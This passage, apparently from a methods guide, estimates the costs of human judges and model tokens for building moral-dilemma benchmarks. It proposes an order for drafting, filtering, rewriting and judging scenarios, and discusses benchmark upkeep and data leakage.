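| Adversarial filtering | WinoGrande | 26% |

A high yield can mean good drafts or a lax check, so these figures are only a rough guide for a new project.

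Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 crowdsourced answers to reading-comprehension questions, about $1.40 each. Judgments on everyday dilemmas can be much cheaper. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked 55 people to choose one of four actions in about 110 situations each, based on Reddit posts. People who passed the attention checks received $20 for an estimated two hours. The study cost $1,303.40 including the recruitment platform's fee, or about $0.25 per usable answer.

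The low price may have affected quality. When the survey repeated five situations with the options in a different order, people made the same choice only 69.4% of the time. Some who switched may have been undecided, but others may have been hurrying.

Hourly rates vary more. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a dataset of moral judgments about images and text, paid crowdworkers $12 an hour. Gill and colleagues paid language researchers $16. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of grading professional work, the legal annotators who were paid typically received $100 to $150.

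Models are far cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. A draft that takes 1,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, mostly reasoning, costs about 13 cents with Fable 5.2, 3 cents with Sol and a sixth of a cent with Luna. A higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token, but OpenAI warns that it can change how many tokens a request uses.

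A cheap model may check scenarios nearly as well as an expensive one. *MoReBench* compared models as graders of whether answers met its criteria. GPT-5 at high effort cost $156.12 to grade 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria, and scored 77.5 on a 100-point measure of agreement with human experts. GPT-oss-120b cost $1.91 and scored 76.3. Checking a scenario is a different task, so a team should run a similar comparison on its own items.

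### Two budgets for 1,000 scenarios

The yields, token counts and working times in these budgets are all assumptions. Fable 5.2 writes the drafts. Three models at Sol's price check each draft for validity, and a fourth checks for repeated plots and surface cues. Each check uses 1,500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

In the second budget, people also rewrite the surviving drafts, at $16 an hour. The budget allows ten minutes to rewrite each draft and four for a second person to review it. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching text and images, reports these times for annotating and validating a question. Rewriting a dilemma well could easily take longer.

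| Step | Cost per item | Assumed yield | Automatic checks only | With rewriting and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | $0.128 | – | 4,000 items: $512 | 5,000 items: $640 |
| Validity check by three models | $0.039 | 50% | 4,000 items: $156 | 5,000 items: $195 |
| Check for repeated plots and cues | $0.013 | 50% | 2,000 items: $26 | 2,500 items: $33 |
| Human rewriting | $2.67 | 100% | – | 1,250 items: $3,333 |
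| Human review and repeat of both automatic checks | $1.12 | 80% | – | 1,250 items: $1,398 |
| 100 judges at $1.40 | $140 | 100% | – | 1,000 items: $140,000 |
| Total | | | $694 | $145,599 |

If the second check passed only 10% of drafts instead of the assumed 50%, the first budget would still be only about $3,500.

That price doesn't include any human evidence that the scenarios are valid or realistic. Poole and Jahanbakhsh filtered their scenarios in much this way. Their model validators also labelled the main value behind each side, and the team discarded a scenario if either label didn't match the intended value. But GPT-5 both helped to write the scenarios and served as a validator, so its blind spots could affect both steps. Having two people each review a random sample of 100 scenarios, at four minutes per scenario, would add only about $210 and reveal common faults.

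The first budget also leaves out the work of developing the prompts. While Gill and colleagues developed and tested theirs, a team member checked 421 questions and 926 edits by hand. At four minutes each, that is 90 hours, or about $1,400 at $16 an hour, twice the cost of the whole automatic pipeline. Gill and colleagues also warn that making items harder would mean repeating the cycle of generation, validation, human answers and model testing, perhaps many times, whereas both budgets cover only one round.

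Judges account for 96% of the second budget, but $1.40 per judgment is probably too much for a short dilemma, because Gill and colleagues' crowdworkers had to read a passage and work out an answer. At Huang and colleagues' rate of $0.25 per judgment, the judges would cost $25,000 and the whole set about $31,000. A forum-length post with follow-up questions might take three minutes to judge. At $12 an hour plus a one-third platform fee, each judgment would cost $0.80, and the judges would cost $80,000.

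Not every scenario needs 100 judges. Ten people could judge each of the 1,000 scenarios, and 100 new people could then judge each of the 200 that look contested. At $1.40 a judgment, the first round would cost $14,000 and the second $28,000, for a total of $42,000, compared with $140,000 for 100 judgments of every scenario. The estimates of how opinion splits on the other 800 would be rough, which matters less if those scenarios have a defensible reference answer.

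### How one step can undo another

Running cheap checks first saves money, but it also determines which drafts reviewers see. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, a model rejects drafts that break written rules and people review the rest. One rule requires any conflict to come from objective circumstances, such as limited resources or an approaching deadline. A rule like this could fill a dataset with deadlines, and reviewers who see only the drafts that pass might not notice what was removed, so they should also see a sample of the rejected drafts.

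Rewriting can bring cues back, as it did in WANLI's pilots when crowdworkers revised freely. If the filter runs before the rewriting, no later step will catch them.

Repetition can also return after deduplication. Hao and colleagues removed near-duplicates twice, once from the basic situations and once from the dilemmas, but annotators added reasons and severe consequences after both rounds. If they gave many characters the same disapproving father, neither round could have removed that repetition.

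Filtering after balancing can undo the balance. Suppose a team has 100 scenarios about loyalty against honesty and 100 about justice against mercy, and a filter keeps 60 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The team could restore the balance by cutting the first group to 10, but it would lose 50 of its 70 remaining scenarios.

The alternative is to fill the gaps, as in *SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark for AI mediators that uses real conflicts. It drops any scenario that the parties resolve without a mediator and looks for a new real case, until each of eight domains has five scenarios. In the example above, adding 50 scenarios about justice against mercy at the same 10% yield would take another 500 drafts. Drafting and checking them is cheap, but if only one plot tends to pass the filter, the new scenarios will repeat it, so the team has to compare them with the scenarios it already has.

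Changing the substance of a scenario makes the human judgments of it out of date, because even small edits can shift people's choices, as in Sauter and Schirmer's survey. If an editor adds the unpaid van repair after 100 people have judged Mark's claim, collecting a new split of judgments costs another $140. Deleting a scenario leaves the other scenarios' splits valid but wastes the $140 spent on judging it.

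Filters that need a correct answer complicate the order of steps, because people may have to supply that answer before the filters can run. A few reviewers can do this for items with a defensible reference answer, and the team can bring in the large group of judges later. Contested items avoid the problem because they skip these filters.

### A sensible order

These effects suggest the following sequence:

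1. Set quotas for each kind of conflict, relationship and setting, and choose seed cases to fit them.
2. Draft several times as many scenarios as the quotas require, preferably with generators that won't appear in the ranking.
3. Run the cheap automatic checks for format, conflict and repeated plots.
4. Have people rewrite the survivors, and have other people answer them without seeing the intended answer.
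5. Repeat the automatic checks on the rewritten text, run the partial-input test, and apply any filter, keeping or deleting paired scenarios together.
6. Refill any quota that has fallen short, sending the replacements through steps 2 to 5.
7. Show each scenario to about ten people, with follow-up questions about unclear wording and missing facts. Repair the faulty ones and repeat step 5 for them.
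8. Fix the text, then collect the final judgments from new people.

No one appears to have tested this sequence against another on moral scenarios. Simple arithmetic justifies running the cheap checks first, as long as they don't reject good drafts. WANLI's pilots support repeating the cue tests after rewriting, and Sauter and Schirmer's survey supports fixing the text before the final judgments. The rest, including the placement of the quotas and the ten-person pilot, is based on reasoning alone.

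Testing the order of steps 4 and 5 would be fairly cheap. A team could rewrite and then filter one copy of a set of drafts, and do the reverse with a second copy. A model that wasn't used in the filtering would then try to answer both sets from the options alone.

### Upkeep

A filtered dataset gets easier as models improve. When WinoGrande came out in 2019, the best model scored 79.1% on it. By 2022, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, another model had reached 91.2%, even though the field had made little progress in common-sense reasoning.

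Filtering again with a newer model restores the difficulty but removes more items each time. In most of the experiments by Phang and colleagues, the first pass alone removed more than half of the test items, and it tended to remove more when the filter model was stronger. Replacing half of a set of 1,000 scenarios would cost about $350 under the first budget and $73,000 under the second. Repeated filtering would also leave more and more items with doubtful labels. For a moral dataset, it may be better to repeat only the partial-input test with each new generation of models and repair the scenarios that fail.

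Any change to the items also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. The team should number its versions and run a few of the same models on both the old and new versions.

Scenarios can also leak into training data. To limit this, *MoReBench* planned to publish 500 of its 1,000 scenarios and keep the rest private. If the split is random, a model that hasn't seen the public half should score about the same on both halves. A new model that scores much higher on the public half has probably been trained on it or on material derived from it.

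A private set doesn't stay entirely private once people use it. The judges have to read it, and some may paste a scenario into a chatbot. The companies whose models are tested also receive the text. Anthropic, for example, retains data for 30 days by default for its Fable models, as a safety monitoring requirement. Retaining the scenarios isn't the same as training on them, but the team should check each company's terms before sending any.

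When a scenario leaks, the replacement should come from a new seed case with the same kind of conflict, and it needs its own judges. Replacing 100 scenarios a year would cost about $14,600 under the second budget. A team could instead prepare 1,200 scenarios at the start and hold 200 in reserve. That would add about $29,000 to the initial cost, but the same people could judge the reserve scenarios along with the rest, so the splits would be comparable.
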